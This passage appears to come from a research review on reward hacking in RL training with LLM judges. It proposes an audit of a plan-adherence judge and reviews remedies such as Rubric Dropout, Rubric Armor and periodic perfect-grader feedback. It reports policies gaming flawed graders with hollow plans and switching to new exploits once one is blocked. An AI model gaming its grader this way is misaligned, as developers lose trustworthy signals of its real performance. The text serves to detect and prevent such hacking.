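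Selection error describes only the judge, so an audit should also measure what the policy produces. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes searching for wrong outputs that a verifier accepts. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes checking models before training. Three unrelated models already produced the wrong outputs that a faulty set of tests rewarded, so training only had to make those outputs more common.

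An audit of an adherence judge could combine these ideas:

1. Sample the fine-tuned policy before reinforcement learning begins. Lyu and colleagues used 16 responses to each of 250 problems, about 5% of the responses in one training run. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 samples, its exposure is probably below 0.2 with 256 responses per step.
2. Have people label which plans use the preplan's strategy and which are hollow, and record other suspicious patterns, such as plans too vague to contradict anything.
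3. Score these plans with the same judge, prompt and settings that training will use.
4. For each pattern, compare its average score with that of faithful plans for the same problems, and multiply the difference by how often the policy produces it.
5. Report the results for problems that the policy always solves separately.

If hollow plans are rare, researchers can write some to measure the judge's error on them, but they should still use the policy's own samples to estimate how often such plans occur. They should also repeat the audit during training. In two of Lyu and colleagues' runs, blocking the first exploited pattern delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps before the policy began exploiting another.

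### Remedies and their measured effects

One remedy is to vary the rubric so that the policy cannot rely on any single criterion. Rubric Dropout, by Yang, Guo and colleagues, ignores a random part of the rubric at each step and scores every response in a group on the same remaining criteria. With about half the criteria left out, a stronger judge gave an 8-billion-parameter model a late-training score of 30.1% on a medical benchmark, compared with 28.2% with the full rubric, and 57.4% on a science benchmark, compared with 50.4%. The method slowed the decline in scores but did not stop it, as the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric.

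Near-duplicate criteria weaken this method, because when one is dropped, the other can still reward the same habit. Dropping similar criteria together gave better results in both subjects. PPC's judge gives a single score, so to use the method, developers would first have to split that score into separate checks, such as whether the plan uses the recommended tool and whether it handles each pitfall.

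Developers can also repair a rubric before training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes a bad response that satisfies every criterion, another confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. After up to seven rounds, grading with the revised rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best alternative. Accuracy was 71.7% when possible defects were only described and no response containing them was written.

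Policies trained with the repaired rubrics had the best result on 13 of 15 measures, often by a small margin. Yang, Zhang and colleagues did not measure hacking directly during training, so they have only indirect evidence that the method prevents it. To apply the method to plan adherence, developers could have the attacking model write hollow plans that score a 5, then revise the judge's prompt until the judge rejects them.

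A small amount of reliable feedback can help too. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect grader at one step in ten, which mostly removed the plateau caused by a flawed grader. Preventing the collapse required the perfect grader at every second step. The policy usually kept using the trigger but combined it with correct work. *Qwen-AgentWorld* takes 10% of its reward from exact checks for a similar reason, though the Qwen Team does not report how much this reduced hacking. Plan adherence has no perfect grader, so the closest equivalent would be occasional scores from people or a much stronger judge.

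Using a stronger judge does not fix a rubric that rewards the wrong thing. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, describes a case in which Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with a strong judge. Other judges, working without the rubric, still preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% of prompts.
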